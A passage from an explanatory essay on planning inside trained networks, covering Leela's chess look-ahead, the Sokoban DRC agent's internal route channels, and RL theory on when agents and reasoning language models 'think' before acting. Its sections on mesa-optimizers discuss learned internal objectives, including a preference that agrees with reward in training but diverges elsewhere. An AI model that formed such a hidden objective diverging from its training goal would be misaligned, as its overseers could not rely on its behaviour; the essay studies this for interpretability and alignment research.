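| Puzzles | Win probability before the move | Average after one move, weighted by the policy | Win probability after the correct move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 21.6% | 23.0% | 75.6% |
| Solved | 63.0% | 70.4% | 88.6% |

The middle column averages the win probabilities after each legal move, weighted by how likely the network is to play that move, which is the evaluation step of policy iteration. The first two columns nearly agree for the forgotten puzzles, so the value head roughly matches how well the network's own policy would do. A Bellman backup would take the best move instead of the average, and the forgotten puzzles would then score at least 75.6%. The value head learned from games between players who search and would usually find the win, so its estimate ought to be higher. In the five-cell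 corridor, the same mistake would be a table with the right value in cell 4 and a value in cell 3 that is still too low, which one more backup would correct.

### A small search, or many patterns

A commenter on Jenner's online post about the paper argued that none of the experiments can distinguish look-ahead from recognition of *multi-move patterns*. In the knight puzzle, a network could learn from many examples that a knight move to g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8, another piece covers g8, and a rook can reach the h-file. It would learn the exceptions one by one, such as a black knight on g2 that guards h4. Patching h4 would hurt this network too, because it would also need information about that square. However, look-ahead can solve a combination unlike anything in training, while a pattern works only if training included enough similar cases.

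Jenner replied that there is no sharp boundary. A rule could apply to those exact squares, to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board, to any checkmate by a rook, or to any threat that a piece can block. If we keep making the rule more general, we eventually get an algorithm. Jenner places Leela somewhere in the middle because its attention heads do similar work in many positions. Cruz's finding that L12H12 serves both third and fifth moves supports this, although Cruz says the experiments can't settle whether the network plans or matches patterns.

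Some failures are better explained by pattern matching than by look-ahead. Lin and colleagues describe a position in which White can give checkmate immediately with the queen, but the network gives this move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. When they removed a white pawn on g2 that is irrelevant to the checkmate, the probability of the queen move rose to 91.7%. They traced the mistake to features that overestimate the need for defense. A procedure that tried each move and checked for mate would not depend on that pawn. This is a single selected example, and the network could still look ahead in other positions.

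Unusual starting positions are another possible test. In Fischer random chess, the pieces on each player's back row start in a shuffled order. The 9-million-parameter ChessBench network of Ruoss and colleagues had a blitz rating of 2054 in ordinary chess but only 1539 in Fischer random. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a 270-million-parameter network that still chose legal moves in very unfamiliar positions and found good moves in unusual puzzles, but it was weaker at Fischer random chess than programs that search.

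Neither of these networks is Leela, and the test can't fully distinguish between the two accounts. A program that searches must also evaluate the positions at the end of its lines, and if it learned to do that from ordinary chess, it too might play worse from an unusual starting position.

The reader who raised the objection suggested a better experiment, which would train a network both to choose moves and to predict whether a position leads to a forced checkmate. The prediction examples would omit one type of checkmate, but the move examples would include it. A network that looks ahead could still predict the omitted type by following the moves it has learned to choose and recognizing the mate at the end, while a network that relies on patterns would have learned none that connect the starting position with that mate. Jenner expected even a pattern-based network to pass if the omitted type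 was narrow, because both tasks would share most of the network. The omitted type would therefore have to be broad, such as all checkmates on the back row.

Researchers could also look for the steps of a search inside the network. If the network plays out a line of moves, it should represent the resulting board and evaluate it with much the same computation it uses for a real one. Changing the evaluation of one such board should then change the choice of the first move predictably, including in combinations that never appeared in training. The existing experiments find the landing squares of future moves, which are only part of such a board.

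The evidence so far favors something between the two accounts. Leela has reusable mechanisms for relating future moves to the present one, which memorizing positions would not require. But the irrelevant pawn and the unrecognized wins suggest these mechanisms are unreliable and work alongside many learned preferences that can outweigh them. Distilling a search into the weights seems to have preserved some of its intermediate results, but it is unclear whether it preserved the procedure that compares lines and picks the best.

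### Whether Leela's network is a mesa-optimizer

A mesa-optimizer must search among options and score them by an objective represented inside it. A collection of tactical patterns does neither, even if the patterns include future squares. Training selected the patterns because they help win games, but the network would not use winning as a standard for comparing moves. A small internal search would meet the first condition. Jenner strongly suspects that Leela sometimes compares several lines, but says the evidence is anecdotal.

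The second condition is harder to meet. A search specialized for chess could rely on many separate signs of a good move, such as an exposed king or an undefended queen, without representing the goal of winning anywhere. Jenner thinks Leela is quite unlikely to contain a general search whose objective someone could replace. The value head estimates the chance of winning, but this is a separate output that the policy head doesn't use when choosing a move. The forgotten puzzles show that the two outputs can differ widely.

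On present evidence, Leela's network does not meet the definition. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, so a looser one could include a network that uses rules of thumb to compare a few lines of play. Their prediction about DQN remains unresolved, because Leela learned from a search that people wrote.

Another reader of the post suggested that an explicit objective might not matter much for safety. If researchers could read off the future actions that make a model's present action worthwhile, they could notice a dangerous plan without finding a goal. Jenner agreed in part but doubted that the chess results would carry over easily. In chess, the researchers knew the correct line in advance and could check whether the network represented it. But with a model acting in the real world, they might not know the reason for even one action.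 Even in Leela, Jenner wrote, the experiments could not have distinguished a network trying to win from one with a different aim that usually leads to winning.

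## The Sokoban agent

Leela's network learned to copy the results of searches, so it is not very surprising that it contains traces of look-ahead. The Sokoban agent had no search to copy and learned the puzzle game from rewards, using targets partly bootstrapped from its own value estimates. It still works out its moves when it acts, which makes it a stronger counterexample to the idea that value learning leaves a model no need to search.

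### The puzzle and the network

A Sokoban level is a small grid with walls, four boxes and four targets. The agent moves up, down, left or right, and pushes a box by walking into it. It can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The agent earns 1 for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level. It loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every move.

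In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a network called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) on 900,000 computer-generated levels. Its memory has the same layout as the board, with a list of numbers for each square. Each layer updates a square's numbers from the 3 × 3 patch around it, using the same weights everywhere on the board. The main version, DRC(3,3), has three of these layers and runs the whole stack three times before each move, for a total of nine steps of computation. The memory carries over to the next move. The design includes no search tree or model of the game.

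After a billion moves of training, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of new levels. It had trained on levels with four boxes, but its success rate fell by only 3.5 points on levels with seven. Guez and colleagues then gave it up to ten extra steps of computation at the start of a level, during which it could not move. This raised its success on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%. They defined planning by such behavior, so their results did not show what happened inside the network.

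### How training used value estimates

Like AlphaZero's network, DRC has a policy head and a value head, which here estimates the discounted reward still to come. The training method, V-trace, is an actor-critic method, in which the value head (the critic) helps to judge the moves of the policy head (the actor). A target for the value head adds up n real rewards and then uses the network's own estimate for the rest:

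$$g_t^{(n)}=R_t+\gamma R_{t+1}+\dots+\gamma^{n-1}R_{t+n-1}+\gamma^n v(h_{t+n})$$

Here h is everything the agent has observed so far, and v(h) is the value head's estimate. If the target is 4 and the estimate is 3, training raises both the estimate and the probability of the move the agent took.

Guez and colleagues used a discount of 0.97 and divided play into stretches of 20 moves. They averaged the targets for different n, with λ set to 0.97, which favors large n. By the standard formula, a target at the start of a stretch uses about 15 real rewards on average before it switches to an estimate. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) retrained the agent with λ at 0.5, which lowers the average to two. This second agent therefore learned its values largely from other value estimates. Researchers have studied its internals in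 the most detail.

These targets contain no maximum over moves, so the method is closer to policy iteration than to Q-learning. The DRC agent shows that training with bootstrapped values can produce a planner. But it doesn't settle the prediction by Hubinger and colleagues about DQN, because DQN acts on stored Q-values and has no policy head.

### Reading and changing the plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3) agent. For every square, they used probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer for each. Each probe was given only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for that square. These probes did far better than probes given the board itself, so the agent's memory held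 information about the future that was not simply visible nearby on the board.

The predictions for single squares combine into routes. The routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some levels the network starts with a short route that runs into an obstacle, then replaces it with a longer one. When the researchers held the agent still for five moves, the probes predicted its later behavior better with almost every pass through the layers.

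To test whether the agent uses these routes, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally took the short route. They then added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares of the short route, and the pattern for the right direction to the start of the long one. When they made these changes in the last layer, the agent solved the level by the long route in 98.8% of the walking levels and 80.6% of the pushing levels. With random patterns of similar size, it did so in 27.8% and 4.1%.

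They also tested the agent every million moves during the first 50 million moves of training. It reliably benefited from extra thinking time only once the probes could read its plans well. Many things improve during training, so this correlation would be weak evidence alone, but it fits the results of the interventions.

Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the work on much harder levels. Their probe for box movements predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happened. Changing the plan was more difficult in these levels. They got a box to go in a particular new direction 49.3% of the time, and in at least one of the alternative directions in 82.5% of cases. The same test on the agent's own walking route gave only 7.1% and 20.7%, probably because the agent mostly goes wherever it must to carry out the box plan.

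The agent tended to resist interventions that would get a box stuck. When the researchers forced it onto a poor route and then stopped interfering, it usually found a better one and followed it. A network that had only stored a route for each level would have no obvious way to do this.

### Walking in circles

The agent sometimes walks in a small circle without touching a box, even though each move carries a penalty of 0.1 in this version of the game. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the circles mostly serve to give the agent more time to compute.

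Most circles begin in the first five moves of a level, when the plan is least complete. The plan is also worse than usual when a circle begins. The probe's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that penalizes both missed and false predictions, was 51% at the start of a circle and 68% at the same point in other episodes. It then rose by 0.96 points per move during circles, compared with 0.60 elsewhere.

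Holding the agent still for six moves at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. The researchers also waited until the agent was about to circle, then made it stand still for as many moves as the circle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the same path as it had after circling for at least 30 moves. They also retrained the agent with the option of standing still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller they made this penalty, the more often standing still replaced circling, while the total time spent on the two stayed about the same.

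A probe for whether the agent was currently circling did badly. The network may therefore have no separate representation of taking time to think, and may just not push a box while its plan is unsettled.

### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the weights of the same retrained network. Its three layers have 32 *channels* each, and every channel is a grid laid over the board. They found that 59 of the 96 channels directly hold the plan, as the future routes of the boxes and the agent, and called these *path channels*. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high number on a square means that a box on that square will go right.

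To test this labeling, they erased the information a channel carried over from earlier steps but let the network recompute the channel from the current board. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference, since doing the same to a random 37 of them still cut the rate by 41.3%.

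Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover moves further ahead. This lets the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times. A long-term channel holds the later move until the earlier one is done, and then the later move passes into a short-term channel.

The network builds and uses a route in roughly this way:

1. *Start.* The first weights detect boxes, targets and the agent, and raise the path channels on the squares next to them.
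2. *Extend.* Other weights lengthen each route by one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. They favor going straight and turn mainly when the way ahead is blocked.
3. *Stop.* Walls and other obstacles put negative numbers into the path channels, which keep a route from running through them.
4. *Prune.* The weights that lengthen routes also carry these negative numbers back along a blocked route and erase it.
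5. *Choose.* Where two directions compete on one square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.
6. *Act.* The agent's channels copy the box route, shifted by a square because the agent has to stand behind the box. The network then reads off the next move.

The weights in step 2 are small grids called *kernels*. The kernel for pushing right raises the number in the next square to the right, where the box would end up. This is part of a model of the game, although the designers did not supply one or train the network to predict the next board.

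Steps 3 and 4 let the network backtrack. In one level, a route growing backwards from a target reached a junction and went straight on, because the kernels for going straight are stronger. It then turned a corner and hit a wall. The negative number from the wall traveled back to the junction and weakened the first route. The other branch took over and met the route coming from the box. When the researchers made the numbers at the wall positive, the network kept the first route and planned to push the box through the wall. In a test on 512 levels, the same change stopped this pruning of bad routes in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones, where negative numbers also have other uses.

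The sweeps in the five-cell corridor spread information in a similar way, but they happened during training and produced a table. The DRC network instead learned a method for producing such a table, which is stored in its weights. It does something like these sweeps each time it acts, on a board it may never have seen.

If this account is right, strengthening the kernels should let the network plan further, and to some extent it does. The original network fails on a 40 × 40 version of the backtracking level because the numbers in the path channels fade after 10 to 15 squares. Multiplying the kernels that maintain the memory by 1.2 let it solve this level. The network's last layers accept only 10 × 10 boards, so the researchers replaced them with a small probe. The main text gives the factor as 1.4, but the appendix shows that with 1.4 the plan gets stuck in a loop.

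Taufeeque and colleagues also found path channels, extension kernels and the competition between directions in four more networks trained from different random weights. The competition appeared after about 19 million moves, less than 1% of the way through training. They haven't yet explained how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving an irrelevant obstacle slightly can change the plan.

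### Why training produced a planner

One likely reason is that the levels are always new. In a level with 40 open squares, the four boxes and the agent can be arranged in about 3.3 million ways. Across 900,000 levels, that makes roughly 3 trillion arrangements, or about 1,500 for every move the retrained agent made in training, so it could not have stored an answer for each. But this only shows that the network had to generalize, which it might have done without planning.

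Guez and colleagues also trained agents on fewer levels. With 10,000 levels, DRC(3,3) did only 6.5 points worse on new levels than on its training levels, while a smaller version, DRC(1,1), did 33.5 points worse. So the larger network learned something general even when it had fewer levels to memorize. Looking for path channels in agents trained on 1,000 levels and on 900,000 would test more directly whether variety in the training levels causes planning.

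The danger of a fatal mistake probably matters too. Taufeeque and colleagues looked at levels that the agent could solve only with six extra thinking steps. Without them, it pushed the first box onto a target about four moves too early and often blocked the rest of the level. A six-move pause reduces the discounted value of every later reward by about a sixth (0.97⁶ ≈ 0.83) and adds six penalties, so it is worthwhile only when the agent would otherwise be quite likely to fail. This may be why the agent learned to pause on some levels instead of all of them.

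A third possible reason is that the network is small. It has 1.29 million weights and applies the same ones to every square, so a local rule that works anywhere takes far fewer weights to store than thousands of whole routes. But Guez and colleagues also tried nine different layers run once per move, instead of three layers run three times. Although it learned more slowly at first, this larger network eventually solved 94% of medium levels, compared with 91.5% for DRC(3,3). A shortage of weights is therefore not the whole explanation, though sharing weights across the board could still help a lot.

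The last reason is that the network has time to compute and somewhere to keep the result. It can continue a plan from one move to the next, and its memory is laid out like the board, so a route can grow from square to square. Guez and colleagues compared it with networks that lack these advantages and with others that have planning built in:

| Network | Design | New levels solved |
|---|---|---|
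| DRC(3,3) | Recurrent, memory laid out like the board | 99% |
| ResNet | Deep, no memory between moves | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | No memory between moves | 92% |
| I2A | Imagines future play with a learned model | 84% |
| Flat LSTM | Recurrent, memory not laid out like the board | 74% |
| ATreeC | Tree search built into the network | 57% |
| Value Iteration Network | Bellman backups built into the network | 56% |

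Recurrence alone is not enough. The flat LSTM solved fewer levels than the networks without memory, and a simpler version of it did not improve with extra thinking time.

The Value Iteration Network is the closest to the sweeps in the corridor. It solved 97% of levels when finding paths through a simple grid, but did badly at Sokoban. This may be because the value of a square in Sokoban depends on where all the boxes are, so one number per square isn't enough. It was also by far the smallest network in the comparison.

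A hand-written search can still solve more levels than the learned one. On the hardest levels, the nine-layer agent solved 80% in less than 48 minutes. A tree search guided by a small DRC network solved 94%, but took 10 hours.

### Agents with different designs

Planning in this sense does not require recurrence. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a ResNet, and a probe could predict about 80% of its box movements 50 steps ahead. The plan formed in the early and middle layers, and the network had to compute it from scratch before each move. It can't use extra time to plan, so walking in circles would not help it. It solved 59.4% of medium levels, compared with 76.6% for DRC(3,3), which has less than half as many weights.

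DRC(1,1), which has a single layer and runs it once per move, falls in between. Its plans improve with time and it walks in circles, but its predictions are worse for moves far ahead. An agent can thus represent a plan without being able to keep improving it, and more thinking time is useful only to an agent that can keep improving its plan.

The evidence outside puzzles is mainly behavioral. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent agents to survive in a 96 × 96 world by finding food and water, sleeping and avoiding predators, while seeing only a 9 × 11 window at a time. In a new world, the agents first explored in widening loops, then took direct routes back to places they remembered. They preferred food patches where they had eaten less before and avoided those where they had met more predators. An agent without recurrence did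 much worse.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues call this behavior planning-like, which seems right. Returning to a good patch requires memory and some way of ranking patches, but the agent doesn't have to compare several future routes. A learned score for each remembered patch would produce much the same behavior. The case for planning in the DRC agent is stronger because researchers found routes represented inside the agent, changed them and watched it follow the new ones.

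In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) had a team of AI agents repeat part of that work. They gave the team the Sokoban environment and a trained agent, but no internet access, and asked whether the trained agent forms plans. On average, the team recovered 8.33 of the 11 findings by Bush and colleagues that Du and Chung had listed in advance, but not the finding that routes grow from both ends.

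This confirms the earlier findings to some extent, but the language models behind the team could have read the 2025 paper in training. Simpler systems using the same models recovered less than a fifth of the findings, so memory of the paper alone was not enough. The exercise used the same puzzle, so it isn't evidence of how common such planners are among other agents.

### Whether the agent has a goal of its own

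To count as a mesa-optimizer, the DRC agent would need an internal search and an internal objective. Taufeeque and colleagues first concluded, with low confidence, that it does not search by comparing plans. They had found signs in 2024 that it replaced one plan with another, but no signs that it held two plans at once or gave each a value.

Their 2025 paper answers the first point. In a level with two equally good routes, both appear in the path channels at the same time, and the slightly stronger one soon suppresses the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed. So the network does hold alternatives and select one, but it compares them square by square and never scores a route as a whole.

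Taufeeque and colleagues now call the agent a mesa-optimizer, and treat the strength of a route in the path channels as the agent's learned value function. Targets raise this strength, obstacles lower it, and the agent follows the stronger route. Unlike the training reward, which penalizes every move, the strength does not depend on the route's length. The agent still normally takes the shorter route, because routes grow at a fixed speed and the shorter one connects first.

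They tested this by writing two unfinished routes into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares left to grow. The network chose the longer route. When they left three squares on the long route and two on the short one, it chose the short route. The network favors routes that connect soon and strongly, which in normal play are nearly always short. The difference is harmless here, and the researchers had to edit the memory to expose it, but it is a small, real example of a learned preference that agrees with the reward in training and differs from it elsewhere.

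This preference is less clearly an objective separate from the search. The preference for short routes comes from the speed at which routes grow, so the network stores no route length that someone could read or change. The preference for targets is easier to locate, because particular weights start routes at targets. One could edit those weights to respond to some other object and see whether the rest of the network then plans to push boxes to it. If it did, the goal would be replaceable in the sense that Jenner doubted Leela's was.

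The value head can't be the objective that chooses between routes, even though bootstrapping trained it directly, because its output doesn't go back into the path channels. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues could predict this output almost perfectly from the network's activations averaged over the board. They suspect that the value head mainly counts the squares the agent still plans to cross. If so, the agent makes its plan first and estimates the value from it, whereas an agent that acts on stored values uses them to choose its actions.

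## Agents that think before they act

The designers of the Sokoban agent fixed how many steps of computation it runs before each move. A reasoning language model can instead write a few words or many thousands before it answers, and reinforcement learning has trained it to write a lot, although only the answer earns a reward. Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, asked when training would favor steps that earn no reward and change nothing outside the agent. Their theory implies that such steps help only while the policy is imperfect, and that enough training removes them.

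### Thinking as an action

Researchers call a problem like the delivery robot's a Markov decision process (MDP). Hanna and Corrado extend this to a *thought MDP* by adding a *thought state*, τ, inside the agent, and *thought actions*, which can change τ but not the outside state s, and earn no reward. At each step the agent uses both s and τ to choose either a thought action or an ordinary action, which can change s and earn a reward but doesn't change τ.

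Hanna and Corrado assume that thought actions are deterministic, that some reward is always reachable, and that no reward is negative. Without the last assumption, an agent that faced only penalties could postpone them forever by thinking. Hanna and Corrado also discount a thought step like any other step.

Under these assumptions, the best policy never thinks. Suppose it did, and that in state s it spent k steps moving from thought state τ to another thought state, τ̃, before it acted. It must act eventually, because thoughts alone earn nothing. Its value would be

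$$v(s,\tau)=\gamma^{k}\,v(s,\tilde\tau)$$

which is less than v(s,τ̃), because γ is below 1. But thoughts have no effect on the outside world, so the agent could make the same moves from τ without thinking first, and earn v(s,τ̃). The policy was therefore not the best one.

Thinking can still appear on the way to the best policy. In policy iteration, the improvement step scores every available action using the values of the current policy. A thought action that leads to τ′ scores γv(s,τ′). To win, it must beat every ordinary action, including the one the policy takes now, whose score is v(s,τ). The agent therefore starts to think only if

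$$\gamma\,v(s,\tau')>v(s,\tau)$$

With a discount of 0.9, switching from thought state τ to τ′ is worthwhile only if the policy already does more than a ninth better from τ′ than from τ. Suppose that from the lobby, the delivery robot uses the mailroom in one thought state, which is worth 2, and goes upstairs in another, which is worth 8.1. Switching from the first to the second is worth 0.9 × 8.1, or 7.29, which is more than 2, so the robot learns to think before it moves.

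Like decision-time planning, a thought step improves the agent's policy in one state at the moment of acting, but it involves no look-ahead. If the improvement step selects several thoughts in a row, each one leads to a higher value than the last. The agent stops thinking when the gain from another thought would no longer make up for the delay. This process requires the initial policy to contain the better behavior somewhere.

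### Ten states

Hanna and Corrado illustrate this with a row of ten states and a goal at the right end. The initial policy always moves left in thought state τ₀ and always moves right in τ₁. The discount factor is 0.9. We can work through the example by hand if we assume that entering state 10 gives a reward of 1 and ends the task.

At first, every state has a value of 0 in τ₀. In τ₁, state 1 has a value of 0.9⁸, or 0.430, because the reward comes on the ninth move. In the first round of improvement, thinking in state 1 scores 0.9 × 0.430 = 0.387 and moving scores 0, so the agent learns to think first. It does the same in every other state except state 9, where moving right earns the reward immediately.

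In the second round, moving right from state 8 scores 0.9 and thinking scores only 0.81, so the agent stops thinking there. In state 7 the two options tie at 0.729. Moving right leads to state 8, where the policy from the first round still thinks, so the agent would lose one step to thinking either way. If the agent keeps its old choice in a tie, it stops thinking in one more state each round:

| Rounds done | Thinks first in | Moves right at once in | Value of state 1 in τ₀ |
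|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | 0 |
| 1 | 1 to 8 | 9 | 0.387 |
| 4 | 1 to 5 | 6 to 9 | 0.387 |
| 10 | none | 1 to 9 | 0.430 |

Hanna and Corrado report this pattern. After one round the agent thinks before moving, after four it thinks only when far from the goal, and after ten it doesn't think at all. Thinking disappears gradually because of how the program breaks ties. If it broke them in favor of moving, the agent would stop thinking after two rounds.

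Without thought actions, an agent that starts in state 1 would earn nothing until the ninth round, because information about the reward moves back only one state per round. With them, it gets 90% of the best possible value after the first round, and the remaining rounds save it only one step. Training then copies into τ₀ the moves the agent previously reached by thinking. This is a clear case of training absorbing what an agent first worked out while acting, although thinking here only selects between two stored policies and does not search through future moves.

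The thinking disappears because the table has a separate entry for every combination of state and thought, thinking takes time, and training continues for enough rounds. If a thought took a thousandth as long as a move, Hanna and Corrado would suggest discounting it by γ^{1/1000}. An improvement of about 0.01% would then justify a thought, and removing it during training would gain almost nothing. If thinking took no time, an agent that thinks first would do exactly as well as one that doesn't.

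### A small network and eleven language models

Hanna and Corrado trained a neural network to imitate an agent that wandered between two opposite corners of a 5 × 5 grid. The agent output "A" before heading for the bottom right and "B" before heading for the top left. These outputs, or thoughts, had no effect on the grid, but the network learned to head for the matching corner after each one. Hanna and Corrado then used reinforcement learning to teach the network a new task, visiting the bottom right and then the top left, and it did not stop thinking.

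The pretrained network learned the task much faster when it could output "A" and "B" than when it could not. Networks without pretraining never learned it. The pretrained network that could not use the two outputs made slow progress, apparently because a few moves down in a row also triggered the journey to the bottom right. In the network that could use them, the share of steps spent on thoughts fell from about 30% to 15% and then leveled off. That is about two thoughts per episode, an "A" at the start and a "B" at the first corner, although the best policy would have needed neither.

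In a reasoning language model, the thought actions are the tokens that don't count towards the answer, such as text inside a marked thinking section. The thought state is all such text the model has written so far. The theory predicts that reinforcement learning will encourage the model to write this text if doing so already improves its answers.

Hanna and Corrado tested this condition on 11 open models, which had to add five four-digit numbers. When the prompt contained only the problem, no model was right more than 7.2% of the time. When it also contained the partial sums, accuracy rose to between 28.5% and 96.1%, depending on the model. For 5709 + 2890 + 4937 + 6482 + 6850, for example, the added text ended in 20018 + 6850, which left the model only one addition to do.

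The condition clearly holds, but the test makes thinking look more useful than it would be at the start of training. Hanna and Corrado wrote the partial sums themselves, all correctly, so the model had only one addition left to do. A model that had to write its own might rarely do so, and would sometimes get them wrong. The researchers didn't train these models afterward, so the test doesn't show how long the thinking would last during training.

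### Why language models keep thinking

The ten-state agent stopped thinking because it returned to the same ten states until its table held the right move for each. But a language model keeps getting new problems. There are about 6 × 10¹⁹ possible addition problems with five four-digit numbers, so the model needs a method that works for all of them, such as writing down partial sums.

A network's capacity is also limited, whereas the proof lets the policy be any table. One limit is memory, and Hanna and Corrado suggest that an agent too small to keep every skill might go on using thoughts to adapt the skills it has. The other limit is computation. A language model produces each token in one forward pass through a fixed number of layers, so a calculation with too many successive steps doesn't fit into a single pass. Written reasoning gets around this because each new token becomes input to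 the next pass. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used probes to look for plans in the internal states of language models and found that the models mostly prepare the next few steps, without a precise plan for the whole solution. This suggests that the models work out much of the solution as they write.

Training also often doesn't penalize thinking. If a correct final answer gets a reward of 1 and there is no discounting (γ = 1), a correct answer after 10,000 tokens has the same return as one after ten. The proof that the best policy never thinks requires γ < 1, so it doesn't apply in this case.

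Finally, many training methods for language models don't use a learned value function. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), for example, samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. It doesn't estimate, partway through an answer, whether stopping would do as well as thinking further, which is the comparison that removed the thought from state 8. Instead, it gives the same credit to every token in a successful answer, including tokens that contributed nothing.

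### Putting a price on length

The missing value function probably matters less than the missing price, because GRPO shortens reasoning when the reward depends on length. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, gave a correct answer a reward of γ^K, where K is the number of reasoning tokens before it. For γ close to 1, the expected reward of a policy is approximately

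$$p\,\big[1-(1-\gamma)(L-1)\big]$$

where p is its chance of success and L the average length of its successful attempts. Ayoub and colleagues prove that if γ is close enough to 1, the best policy first maximizes accuracy and then, among equally accurate policies, has the shortest successful attempts.

Suppose one policy is right 90% of the time with 200 tokens of reasoning, and another is right 89% of the time with 100. With a discount factor γ of 0.9999 per token, the 200-token policy scores 0.882 and the 100-token policy scores 0.881. With γ at 0.999, the scores are 0.737 and 0.805, so training would favor the faster policy even though it is slightly less accurate.

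The theorem compares only the policies that a given model can represent. Hanna and Corrado proved that if the model can represent every possible table, the shortest accurate policy does no thinking. But for a real network, even the shortest accurate policy may have to think.

Ayoub and colleagues trained four models on math problems with and without the discount. The discount shortened the average response by 13% to 43%, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.3 points. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model stayed at 91.1% accuracy while its responses shrank from 218 tokens to 170. Accuracy rose by about ten points on the AMC 2023 competition, but that exam is short.

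Part of this success comes from how they chose the discount. Among the settings that did not lower accuracy in training, they picked the one with the shortest responses. Stronger discounts reduced accuracy. The researchers also had to limit how much the model could change in each stage of training, because otherwise it could learn to stop early and forget how to reason. The discount removed unnecessary text, but the models still wrote out much of their reasoning.

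### Training the reasoning into the answer

A more direct approach is to train a model to act as if it had already done its reasoning. *Masked Self-Distillation* (Kalwar, Palod and colleagues, 2026) used two copies of the same Qwen3 model. One copy, the teacher, saw the problem and the first part of a reasoning text, while the other, the student, saw only the problem. The student wrote a response, and training moved its probabilities for each token towards the teacher's. The researchers varied how much of the reasoning the teacher saw. When the teacher saw all of it, the student had to learn to go straight to the solution.

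This worked well on GSM8K. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 94% with about 2,300 tokens of reasoning and solution, and 86% with its thinking mode off. After training to skip all the reasoning, it scored 92% with nearly 300 tokens, about an eighth as many as before. It still needed those tokens because the solution itself contains written steps.

The result was very different for graph coloring, where the task is to color the points of a graph so that no two connected points share a color. The model scored 92% with reasoning and 29% without. Students that skipped between 30% and 70% of the reasoning scored 4 or 5 points above the teacher. Those that skipped all of it wrote about 70 tokens, little more than the list of colors, and scored 12%.

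Kalwar and colleagues also tried ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model to copy the teacher's finished solutions directly. The table compares it with a student that skipped 70% of the reasoning:

| Test | Fine-tuned, no reasoning | Skips 70% of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| New graphs like those in training | 88.7% | 97.5% |
| Harder graphs of the same type | 11.4% | 79.5% |
| Harder graphs of another type | 26.2% | 88.3% |
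| GSM8K | 0.0% | 87.7% |

Training can therefore teach a model to give most of the results of this reasoning directly, at least for graphs like those in the training set. This ability did not carry over to harder graphs, though the model that still wrote out part of its reasoning handled them well. The comparison isn't perfect, because the two models also learned by different methods.

Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *General Decision Models*, went further and removed the written steps altogether. They had Qwen3.8-27B reason about 39,279 multiple-choice questions, twice for each, and recorded the probabilities it gave the options at the end. They then trained the same model to give those probabilities as its first token, without any reasoning. The targets came from the model's own conclusions, whether or not these were correct. On a benchmark of nearly 11,000 questions, the trained model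 almost matched the original with reasoning, but the average hides large differences:

| Questions | Original, no reasoning | Trained to answer at once | Original, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole benchmark | 73.8% | 79.2% | 79.5% |
| NLU-Eval-68 (what a user is asking for) | 75.0% | 87.5% | 82.5% |
| FEVER (checking factual claims) | 95.5% | 97.5% | 85.5% |
| MMLU-Pro (exams in many subjects) | 56.5% | 65.0% | 83.0% |
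| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 46.5% | 51.5% | 80.3% |

The overall scores are close partly because reasoning made the original model worse on some of the tests, such as FEVER. On the two exams, where reasoning helped a lot, Duan and colleagues estimate that training recovered at most a quarter of the gain over the untrained model's first-token answers. They suggest that a model can weigh the evidence for several options in one forward pass, but can't reproduce a chain of intermediate results, even when trained on the final one.

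Their arithmetic tests fit this explanation. They asked models for quotients and square roots rounded to whole numbers, and chose cases close to a rounding boundary. Jev, a commercial model that selects an option without writing out reasoning, gave the exact quotient 44% of the time but came within one of it 97% of the time. Qwen3.8-27B gave exact answers 53% of the time without reasoning and 98% with it.

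Models also differ in how much reasoning they need. With reasoning switched off, OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna and GPT-6-Sol scored 79% and 84% on GPQA, about as well as Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning. The GPT-6 models may just know more science, but the result resembles the trade-off Jones measured in Hex, where more training replaced some of the search during play.

### More computation from the same weights

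Thinking in text may help a language model both by giving it more computation and by letting it draw on skills from pretraining. *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* (Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of computation alone, in agents trained from scratch.

They first prove that some problems require thinking before acting. They treat a policy as a program with a time limit, and construct a problem in which each state contains the code of some program. The correct action is the opposite of what that program would output in that state. A policy with a short time limit is itself such a program, so it fails in the states that contain its own code, once those states are long enough. A policy with enough extra time can simulate the program and do the opposite. The penalty for a mistake can be as large as we like, so the slower policy can be better by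 any amount.

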